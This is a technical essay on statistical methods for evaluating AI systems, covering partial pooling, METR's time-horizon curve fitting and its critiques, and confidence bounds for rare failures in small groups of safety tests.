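Keller and colleagues applied a closely related method, the generalized linear mixed model, to 22 AIs on three benchmarks. In its simplest form, the model is item response theory plus the assumption that question difficulties come from a shared normal distribution. Partial pooling therefore applies to individual questions. If all 22 AIs fail a question, the shared distribution keeps the question's estimated difficulty finite.

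On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, NIST found that the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages but with narrower intervals. This precision depends on the model's added assumptions, so the intervals may be too narrow if the difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution. An evaluator can partly check the assumed distribution by looking at the estimated difficulties, which can also reveal faulty questions.

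These estimates showed that chemistry questions were harder for the AIs than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were much less informative. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts had almost the same median difficulty. A prediction based on these labels would have been hardly better than the overall score, so evaluators should test whether a difficulty label predicts success before they shrink estimates towards a prediction based on it.

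Mixed models also show where more data would help. The AIs scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the penguin task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. Extra runs would therefore improve the fallacy estimate more than the penguin estimate, which mainly needs more questions.

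### When one group is truly different

Partial pooling reduces the average error over all groups, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. If the true rate of a group differs from the prediction by d, the combined estimate is better than the group's own rate only when

d² < 2A + σ²

With A = 0.01 and ten tasks, the limit is 19 points. If the misses are normally distributed, about one group in 17 misses by more than that.

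A group whose true success rate is far from its predicted rate may be the one that matters most. Suppose an evaluator tests an AI on many kinds of cyberattack, with ten tasks each and a predicted success rate of 40%. For one kind, the true rate is 80%. The combined estimate will average 55%, making the AI look much less dangerous in this area than it is. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a study of commercial speech recognition in which error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. Their method moved both rates towards the average, which made the gap look smaller.

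However, if the evaluator chose a group because its result was the most extreme, shrinkage is a sensible correction for regression to the mean. It is less suitable when the evaluator cares about one group from the start, because the average error over the others is then irrelevant. Fogliato and colleagues likewise warn against minimising the average error if only some groups are of interest.

The intervals can also be unreliable for unusual groups. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than those for separate estimates, and on most question sets they contained the true rate at least 90% of the time, averaged over groups. But for the cyberattacks with a true rate of 80%, a standard 95% interval around the combined estimate would contain the true rate only about 3% of the time. The average can stay high despite such failures because the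 intervals for the many ordinary groups contain the true rate more often.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated clinical trials with 25 groups of patients. Separate estimates for each group had the largest errors, but their intervals were accurate. When the treatment's effect differed between groups, 95% intervals from a single estimate for all patients contained the true effect only 2% to 39% of the time in the worst-covered group. All the shrinkage methods had less bias and better coverage than the single estimate, so partial pooling is still much safer than full pooling.

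Publishing the raw counts makes an unusual group easier to notice. For the cyberattacks, an evaluator could report 8 successes in 10, a prediction of 40%, a weight of 38% on the group's own result and a combined estimate of 55%. The observed rate is 40 points above the prediction, while a typical gap would be 16 points, so there is good reason to test more tasks of this kind before relying on the 55%. The weight also shows how much of the estimate comes from the group's own data. For the three SWE-bench Verified tasks that take over four hours, the weight would be only about 11% with A = 0.01, so the published estimate would come almost entirely from the prediction.

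The evaluator can also replace the normal distribution, which causes the problem, with one that has heavier tails. This allows a few groups to be very different from the rest, so estimates for clear outliers shrink less. But with only ten tasks in a group, the data may not show whether an extreme score reflects a real difference or chance.

### When there are few groups

Estimating A from a handful of groups is very unreliable, and most difficulty splits have only three to five. If A is really 0.01 and each group has ten tasks, the estimate of A from four groups will be zero or negative about a third of the time, even if the predictions don't depend on the same data. With 40 groups, this happens about 3% of the time. When the estimate is zero or negative, the formula gives no weight to any group's own results.

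Fogliato and colleagues saw signs of this on two datasets about people, each with fewer than ten groups. Regression alone was more accurate than empirical Bayes on both, possibly because the evaluators could not estimate A well. Both methods were still more accurate than separate estimates, so pooling can still help when the estimate of A is poor.

A hierarchical Bayesian model averages over many plausible values of the spread τ, which avoids an estimate of exactly zero. But with few groups, the model's estimates depend heavily on the prior for τ. In the HiBayES example with coding and reasoning, the prior puts most of its probability on values of τ below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%. The gap between the two domains was 37 points, and the example had thousands of questions, easily enough data to outweigh the prior. With ten questions per domain and τ = 0.1, a domain's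 own results would get a weight of about 2% in its estimate. Evaluators with small groups should therefore repeat the analysis with several priors and report how much the estimates change.

Finding more groups is usually better. An evaluator with results from 20 earlier AIs on four levels of difficulty has 80 groups, one for each combination of AI and level, and can use them to estimate how much a group's rate typically differs from a prediction based on difficulty. This assumes that the new AI deviates from such predictions about as much as earlier ones did, which might not be true of an AI trained in a new way.

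### Checks on held-out tasks

An evaluator can test whether pooling helps by holding out some tasks from each group, estimating the group rates from the rest, and computing the squared difference between each estimate and the held-out result. Noise in the held-out results adds the same amount, on average, to the squared differences for separate and pooled estimates, so it does not bias the comparison.

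*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version of this check for choosing the statistical model and the amount of shrinkage. Held-out data can show whether the plain group rates would have been better, while information criteria such as WAIC can't because they need a full probability model of the data.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), an Apple paper on medical predictions, similarly advises evaluators to go back to separate estimates if no pooled model predicts held-out data well enough. But such a check can't guarantee good intervals. Herlihy and colleagues later tested the Apple method on the diabetes data and found that its intervals contained the true values too rarely.

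Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, ran a demanding test of this kind on four sets of software tasks from the SWE-bench family. Their method runs a new AI on 10% of the tasks and uses the results of earlier AIs to predict its score on the full set. It also allows for uncertainty in each group's success rate, since tasks on which the earlier AIs all had the same results can still turn out differently for a new one. It had the lowest average error of the methods compared on three of the four sets, and the lowest maximum error on all four. Removing the uncertainty about the group rates raised the average error.

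These tests measure accuracy over many groups or for the overall score. They can't confirm the estimate for one small group, because if five of its ten tasks are held out, the success rate on those five has a standard error of about 20 points. An evaluator who needs a reliable figure for that group has to test the AI on more tasks from it.

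## Fitting a success curve over task length

Partial pooling also uses data from other groups to estimate the success rate in a small group, but the evaluator still has to decide where each group begins and ends. If difficulty is measured by a number, such as the time a human takes, the evaluator can instead fit a curve that estimates the AI's success rate at every task length. METR estimates time horizons this way. Each task affects the curve's estimate at all lengths, including lengths far from its own.

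Fitting a curve reduces the variance. Suppose a benchmark has five groups of ten tasks, each group twice as long as the one before, and an AI's true success rates are 75%, 64%, 50%, 36% and 25%. Estimating the middle group's success rate from its own ten tasks gives a standard error of 16 percentage points. Fitting an S-shaped curve to all fifty tasks lowers this to about 8 points, which would otherwise take more than forty tasks of that length. The gain is smaller at the ends of the range, where all the other tasks lie on one side. For the longest group, the standard error falls only from 14 to 10 points.

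But the curve adds bias if it has the wrong shape. If the middle tasks are unusually hard and the true success rate there is 30%, the curve will estimate about 45% on average, because the other forty tasks raise the estimate. Its typical error is then 17 points, slightly worse than the 14 or 15 points from using the group's own results alone.

### METR's logistic curve

For a task that takes a person a time t, METR's curve gives an AI's probability of success as

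p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the logistic function of β × (log h − log t), written without logarithms. For each AI, the evaluator estimates the 50% time horizon h, which is the task length t at which p is one half, and the slope β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for β = 0.6 and 2 for β = 1.

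The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger when the slope is flatter. The 50% horizon is about 10 times the 80% horizon for β = 0.6, but only 4 times for β = 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is about the same as for older AIs.

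To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood,

sum over tasks of wᵢ × [sᵢ log p(tᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − p(tᵢ))]

where sᵢ is the share of runs that succeed at task i, usually out of eight. The weight wᵢ is one over the square root of the size of the task's family, as in METR's averages. This is a compromise between weighting every task equally and weighting every family equally, and dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

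METR calculates the 95% interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It samples task families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. After each round of sampling, it recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. The interval contains the middle 95% of the horizons from many repetitions. It therefore accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for a curve of the wrong shape or noise in the human times.

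These intervals are wide partly because small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. With β = 0.6, an AI that succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, while one that succeeds on 60% of them has a horizon of almost 24 hours. The problem is worst when the horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee explains that METR had little evidence for an upper bound because the AI solved some of the hardest tasks. If a bootstrap sample contains few of the long tasks that the AI failed, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task.

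### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

In 2025, METR's horizon estimates for the leading AIs were between one and four hours. The LessWrong user shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the first suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and on none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

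Going by the groups alone, success falls below 50% at around two hours. The curve can't drop from 60% to 0% within one doubling of task length and still fit the results at other lengths, so it runs below the observed success rates for tasks between half an hour and two hours and crosses 50% much earlier. This bias comes from the curve's smoothness, but the 0% result is weak evidence. An AI with a true success rate of 30% would fail six independent tasks about 12% of the time, and these six weren't very independent, because most came from cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its AIs in cybersecurity. If so, the 0% reflects the subject of the tasks more than their length, and a horizon based on the groups would depend on those six tasks even more than the curve does.

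shash42 also warns that AI companies could raise their horizons easily, even by accident. METR has published descriptions of the tasks, and many are in machine learning and cybersecurity, where companies have their own reasons to train. With 14 tasks in the range, one or two more successes noticeably increase the estimate. The bootstrap can't detect this problem, since it resamples the same kinds of tasks.

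The third criticism is that the horizon adds little to the pooled score. shash42 fixed β at 0.7 for every AI, calculated horizons from the overall success rates alone, and found nearly the same exponential trend. A simple approximation explains why. If task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from a to b, and the curve falls symmetrically around h, the pooled score S is roughly the share of that range that lies below h. Then

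h ≈ a × (b/a)^S

Going from one second to 30 hours takes almost 17 doublings, so each six-point increase in the pooled score doubles the horizon. According to a comment below the post, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The approximation gives ratios of 1.8 and 2.8.

On a fixed suite, the time horizon is largely the pooled score converted to another scale. It is more useful when the suite changes. Adding a hundred very long tasks would lower every AI's pooled score but should barely change the horizons, if the curve has the right shape.

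A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic function. Fitting success with a straight line in log time gave a similar trend. The employee attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread out on a log scale and the AIs' raw scores rising roughly linearly over time. Another commenter estimated success at each length using only tasks of similar length. This made the intervals somewhat wider, since tasks of very different lengths no longer contributed, but the overall trend was again similar.

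People also disputed whether human time predicts success at all without the very short tasks. One commenter repeated METR's analysis without the SWAA tasks of under a minute. The average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 originally, but the share of variance that human time explained dropped from 83% to about 51%. A narrower range of task lengths would lower that share even if the relationship were unchanged, so the stable slope is the more informative result.

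These replies are convincing about the trend, which covers so many doublings that a factor-of-two error in one AI's horizon makes little difference. But the individual estimates are still just as uncertain, and judging whether a new AI is ahead of the trend still depends on the few tasks close to its horizon.

### METR's tests of the curve

By early 2026, the larger suite 1.1 was also nearly too easy, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The estimates for the strongest AIs therefore depended more on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR tested several of its analysis choices, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon.

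METR had already found one mistake. Until 3 March, its software maximised

10 × weighted log-likelihood − β²

instead of the log-likelihood alone. The second term penalises steep slopes, so all the curves were slightly too flat. This was partial pooling by accident, with every slope shrunk towards zero rather than towards a plausible value. A strong AI attempts mostly tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% later and gives a longer horizon. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the effect is reversed. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

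The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% prediction. AIs occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures make the whole fitted curve flatter.

To measure the effect, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. An AI's estimated ability on long tasks shouldn't fall when it makes fewer mistakes on trivial ones, so this is a defect in the curve. For other AIs the 50% horizon barely changed, presumably because their horizons were further below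 the length of the suite's longest tasks.

METR then tried about ten alternatives. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. Some use curves that approach 100% more slowly, and others minimise squared errors, which limits the influence of any one surprising failure. Others assume no formula and average the results of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than METR's standard curve. Their estimates generally stayed within the published interval, but only because it is so wide.

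The choice of tasks mattered just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks changed most AIs' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of that drop. On each of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%.

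A company that trained on public tasks would get a result like this, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate, since the tasks involve optimising code or training runs, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at. In that case, the 12-hour and 7-hour figures are for slightly different mixes of work, and the second isn't a correction of the first. A handful of tasks near the AI's horizon is enough to produce the difference.

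### One slope for every AI

METR also tested how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. For each AI and task family, METR fitted the curve without that family and then predicted the AI's success on the family's tasks. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks from the same family would have remained in the data.

The best predictions came from a logistic curve with a separate horizon for each AI but one slope for all of them. METR had first tried shrinking each AI's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as it increased the shrinkage. A single shared slope is the limit of this shrinkage. The AIs' true slopes seem to differ so little, compared with the noise in estimating them, that partial pooling would give each AI's own slope estimate almost no weight.

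Suppose an AI with a true horizon of 40 hours and a true slope of 0.7 is tested on 30 tasks at each of four lengths (15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours). With one run per task and independent tasks, fitting both the horizon and the slope gives a typical error in the horizon of about a factor of 2.1. Using a shared slope of 0.84 instead biases the horizon estimate, which then centres on about 29 hours, but the estimate varies much less, so its typical error, including the bias, is only a factor of 1.6.

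On real data, the shared slope of 0.84 implied by METR's figures shortens Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and lengthens its 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to about 1.6. The table shows that the curves with and without the shared slope are similar.

| Human time | Own slope (h = 12 h, β = 0.6) | Shared slope (h = 8.4 h, β = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
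| 1 hour | 82% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 42% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

For tasks of up to 12 hours, the two curves differ by at most 8 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error on the suite's long tasks. Either works for estimating the success rate on four-hour tasks. The choice matters much more for a headline horizon, and more still for any claim about tasks longer than a day. The difference between the two horizons may be partly due to noise in the human times, because METR's correction for that noise reduces the first horizon by 36% but the second by only 6%, leaving both at just under 8 hours.

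A shared slope makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every AI (about 5 for a slope of 0.84), so it can't show that AIs are improving on long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon barely rose between March and October 2026 if each month's curve has its own slope. If the curves share a slope of 0.8, the horizon rises from 6 minutes to 26, and the curves still match the published success rates to within about a percentage point. Two groups of long tasks are too little evidence to choose between these fits, so OpenAI would need to publish results for shorter tasks.

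### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Sharing information between AIs also lets researchers test whether a straight line in log time is the right shape. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in two new statistical models, which they fitted to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, using the shared-slope curve as a baseline.

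The first replaces log time with a flexible function f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, while f and β are the same for all AIs. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never goes down. METR had tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, but these did not predict better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their result differed because all the AIs share one f. One AI's results are too noisy to reveal the shape of the curve, but 26 AIs together provide much more evidence about it.

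The second is an item response theory model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × θᵢ

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The family effect accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family, so METR's square-root weights are no longer necessary. The two random effects can be larger at some task lengths than at others. Most sets of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task are unanimous, so the model allows for correlation between those runs and gives less weight to extra ones. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average p over the difficulties that a new task of length t from a new family might have.

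They tested both models on task families left out of the fit, using four scores. The log score and the Brier score measure the predicted probabilities. The other two measure the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for a horizon at success level q adds

- q for every failed run at a task shorter than the horizon;
- 1 − q for every successful run at a task longer than the horizon.

At q = 0.8, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds four times as much to the score as a success on a task longer than the horizon. The expected score is lowest when the horizon is set to the length at which the AI's true success rate is 80%.

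Nguyen and Fithian calculated each score with three weightings: every task equally, every family equally, and METR's compromise between the two. Both models beat the baseline on all 12 resulting measures. The baseline beat METR's original curve, which has a separate slope for each AI, on 11 of the 12. But most of the improvement comes from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the gain is within the margin of error. The three fits are nearly identical for the strongest AIs, so the new models barely change the estimates for them.

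The shape of the fitted f changes how to interpret past progress. It is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs, on average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

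A flat stretch also makes the horizons within it very hard to estimate. A small error in estimated ability moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis, and the new estimates for some GPT-4-era AIs fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The flat stretch may not reflect software work in general, since METR's tasks of that length might happen to be unusually similar in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons match the AIs' estimated abilities almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), more closely than they match the new horizons. The straight-line curve seems to measure general ability on the suite, expressed in minutes. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its minutes and hours aren't accurate. But this agreement depends on f being nearly straight overall, and ability and time horizon would match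 less closely on a suite where f had more bends.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates them:

- the typical horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length;
- the marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of runs at randomly chosen tasks.

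Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 on tasks of typical difficulty, so its 80% horizon on those tasks is one hour. Suppose also that a third of all tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. On one-hour tasks, the AI succeeds on 98% of the easy ones, 80% of the typical ones and 29% of the hard ones, or 69% overall. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success can't go above 100%. Overall success reaches 80% only when tasks are shortened to 24 minutes. At four hours, the gains on easy tasks cancel the losses on hard ones, so the 50% horizon is the same for the full mix as for typical tasks.

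Moss fitted an item response theory model to METR's data and found a much larger gap between typical and marginal horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss initially assumed that METR's figures were typical horizons and concluded that they overstate capability at 80% success by about a factor of ten. That would be a serious error for someone who wants to give an AI a random task of a known length, because the marginal horizon is the right measure for that purpose.

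Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, objected in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits one curve to all runs on all tasks without estimating the average difficulty of tasks at each length, so differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length flatten the curve. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, compared with Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes under the marginal definition. Moss agreed that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that they were truly marginal, since METR doesn't explicitly average over the differences between tasks.

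Alexander Barry, the statistician behind METR's March tests, had built a similar model. Its marginal horizons for recent leading AIs were about twice METR's published 80% horizons, whereas Moss's were a tenth of them. Barry suggested that the results differed because Moss used a single spread of human times for all tasks, including those whose length an expert had only estimated. If an expert labels a ten-hour task as two hours, the model treats it as a two-hour task of extreme difficulty. Barry measured the spread only on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference.

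Barry's explanation is plausible, but later results make a tenfold overstatement very unlikely. When METR used local regression, which averages over tasks of similar length without assuming a formula for the curve, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 67 minutes, versus 70 from the standard curve. Nguyen and Fithian's second model averages over differences in difficulty, as Moss recommends, and its curves for the strongest AIs almost match the shared-slope logistic. In my simplified three-way example, a tenfold gap would require a third of tasks to be about 50 times harder than their length suggests and another third to be about 50 times easier.

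Moss's distinction still matters when fitting an item response theory model, because an 80% horizon read off the difficulty scale is the typical version. The distinction also affects what users should expect, because someone who knows whether their task is easy or hard for its length can predict success better than they could from the average rate alone.

The post's title refers to a separate result about forecasts. Moss fitted four shapes of growth in ability over time, including steady exponential growth in the horizon and faster than exponential growth. All four fit the existing results about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032, on average. With accelerating growth (a quadratic curve), the corresponding dates are November 2027 and December 2029. Adding older AIs to the data hardly helped to distinguish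 the shapes. A success curve can therefore estimate each AI's horizon reasonably well while the long-range forecast still depends on the forecaster's assumptions about growth.

### Longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results by Kinniment and colleagues for public AIs on a suite with much longer tasks. Separate appendices cover how METR estimated the tasks' difficulty and the diagnostics for the time horizons. Drawing on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

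If a working week is 40 hours, this horizon is longer than any task in suite 1.1, none of which took more than 30 hours, so estimating it from that suite would have been pure extrapolation. The longer tasks in the new suite make it possible to measure the horizon, as long as there are enough of them on both sides of it.

In the earlier example of 120 tasks and an AI with a 40-hour horizon, the typical error was a factor of 2.1 with a separate slope. Adding ten one-hour tasks would hardly change this error, because the AI is very likely to succeed at them. Adding ten 64-hour tasks would reduce it to a factor of 1.7, and adding thirty would reduce it to 1.5. These figures assume independent tasks and exact human times, so the real gain would be smaller.

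Exact human times are hardest to get for these tasks. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. If the times are expert estimates rather than measurements, noise in them could lengthen the horizon, as it probably does with suite 1.1.

The new tasks may also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian warned that there is no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relation between log time and difficulty to continue past 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AIs than two-day tasks, horizons will rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will seem to stall. METR can detect either pattern by plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AIs against human time, but not from a straight-line fit alone.

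A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated with suite 1.1. The difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the suites contain different tasks, METR removed the penalty on steep slopes between the two estimates, and the estimates may cover different periods.

Some of the new tasks require judgement, and human time may predict success on them poorly. Newsroom America reports that AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI might succeed at most week-long programming tasks and still fail a short task of this kind, so a single curve fitted to both would have a lower horizon and a flatter slope, and would describe neither kind of work well. Separate curves would avoid that bias, but each would be fitted to fewer tasks.

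## Small groups and rare failures in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators often need an AI's failure rate under a specific condition, such as requests about pathogens, attacks above a certain severity, or use with the safeguards switched off. Test cases that meet such a condition tend to be few, and failures among them rare, so the data become too sparse even sooner than they do for long software tasks.

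A low pooled failure rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose a test has 970 ordinary requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and 30 requests in a coded format, each with a 20% chance. The pooled rate is (0.97 + 6) / 1,000, or about 0.7%. That is a fair estimate of how often users get harmful answers if they send coded requests as rarely as the test does. But someone who wants a harmful answer can send only coded requests once they find the format, and each will have a 20% chance of producing one.

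### The rule of three

If an AI fails with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean result is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −log 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. With 300 runs and no failures, the bound is 1.0%, and with 30 it is 9.5%. If the 300 runs are split into ten groups of 30, an evaluator can say the average failure rate is below about 1%, but the rate in any one group could still be 9%. The rule is common in medicine. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues recommended in 1995 that doctors report such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred.

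An upper bound on a failure rate is useful for a decision only if someone has set a limit to compare it with. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set a limit of 20% in advance for its own false-positive rate. It wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so it passed. With a limit of 10%, the same result would have failed, and passing would have required at least 29 components with none wrongly admitted.

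The required number of runs grows quickly once failures appear. To show with 90% confidence that an AI fails less than 5% of the time, an evaluator needs about 45 runs without a failure, as *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates for a simulated robot. By the same exact binomial method, the evaluator needs 77 runs if there is one failure and 105 if there are two. *CORE-RL* suggests starting with few runs and adding more only while the AI still has a realistic chance of passing. This saves runs, but it can give the AI several chances to pass. An AI with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 10% chance of passing at 45 runs. If the evaluator checks again at 77 and 105 runs without adjusting the bounds for repeated checks, the AI's overall chance of passing rises to almost 18%.

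Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often an unsafe AI would get a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. An AI with a true failure rate of 1% would do so 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

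Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an AI from 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If each of the four prompts led to between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

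### The worst of many groups

Splitting the results can also make a safe group look dangerous. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups with 30 runs each, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them. The chance that a given group has two or more failures is

1 − 0.98³⁰ − 30 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹ = 0.12

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%. The evaluator will almost certainly find a group with an observed rate of 6.7% or more, and there is a 36% chance of finding one with at least 10%.

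The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 20 groups, the threshold for each would be 0.25% instead of 5%. The next table shows the effect of requiring more failures before flagging a group.

| Failures needed to flag a group | Chance of any false alarm in 20 groups at 2% | Chance of flagging a group with a true rate of 10% |
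|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 92% | 82% |
| 3 of 30 | 36% | 59% |
| 4 of 30 | 6% | 35% |

Requiring four failures nearly eliminates false alarms, although it falls just short of the strict Bonferroni threshold. But it misses about two thirds of the groups that are really five times as dangerous as the rest, and in a safety evaluation, missing a dangerous group may be a worse error than raising a false alarm.

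New runs improve this trade-off far more than changing the threshold does. The evaluator can flag every group with at least two failures, run each flagged group another 100 times, and raise the alarm only if at least six of the new runs fail. If every group has a true failure rate of 2%, this procedure takes about 240 extra runs on average and causes a false alarm 4% of the time. The procedure catches a group with a true failure rate of 10% about 77% of the time. Only the new runs should count, because the flagged groups were picked for their original results.

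Naming the groups in advance also helps. An evaluator who names one group before the test can flag it at three failures, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who looks for what the failures have in common only after reading the results has in effect searched an unknown number of groups, and so can't tell how large the correction should be. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling and decision criteria before they decide on deployment.

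Groups with no observed failures need similar care. If all 20 groups had a true failure rate of 9.5%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed no failures in 30 runs, and the evaluator would be wrong to certify that group as below 9.5%. An upper bound that accounts for selecting groups with no failures is 18%. This correction isn't necessary if the evaluator approves the AI only when every group has no failures, because a single group with a true rate above 9.5% would then block approval at least 95% of the time, however many other groups there are.

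### The 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

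The 95% Wilson intervals are about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. With nine successes across the 20 runs, two versions of equal ability would differ by at least the observed amount 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

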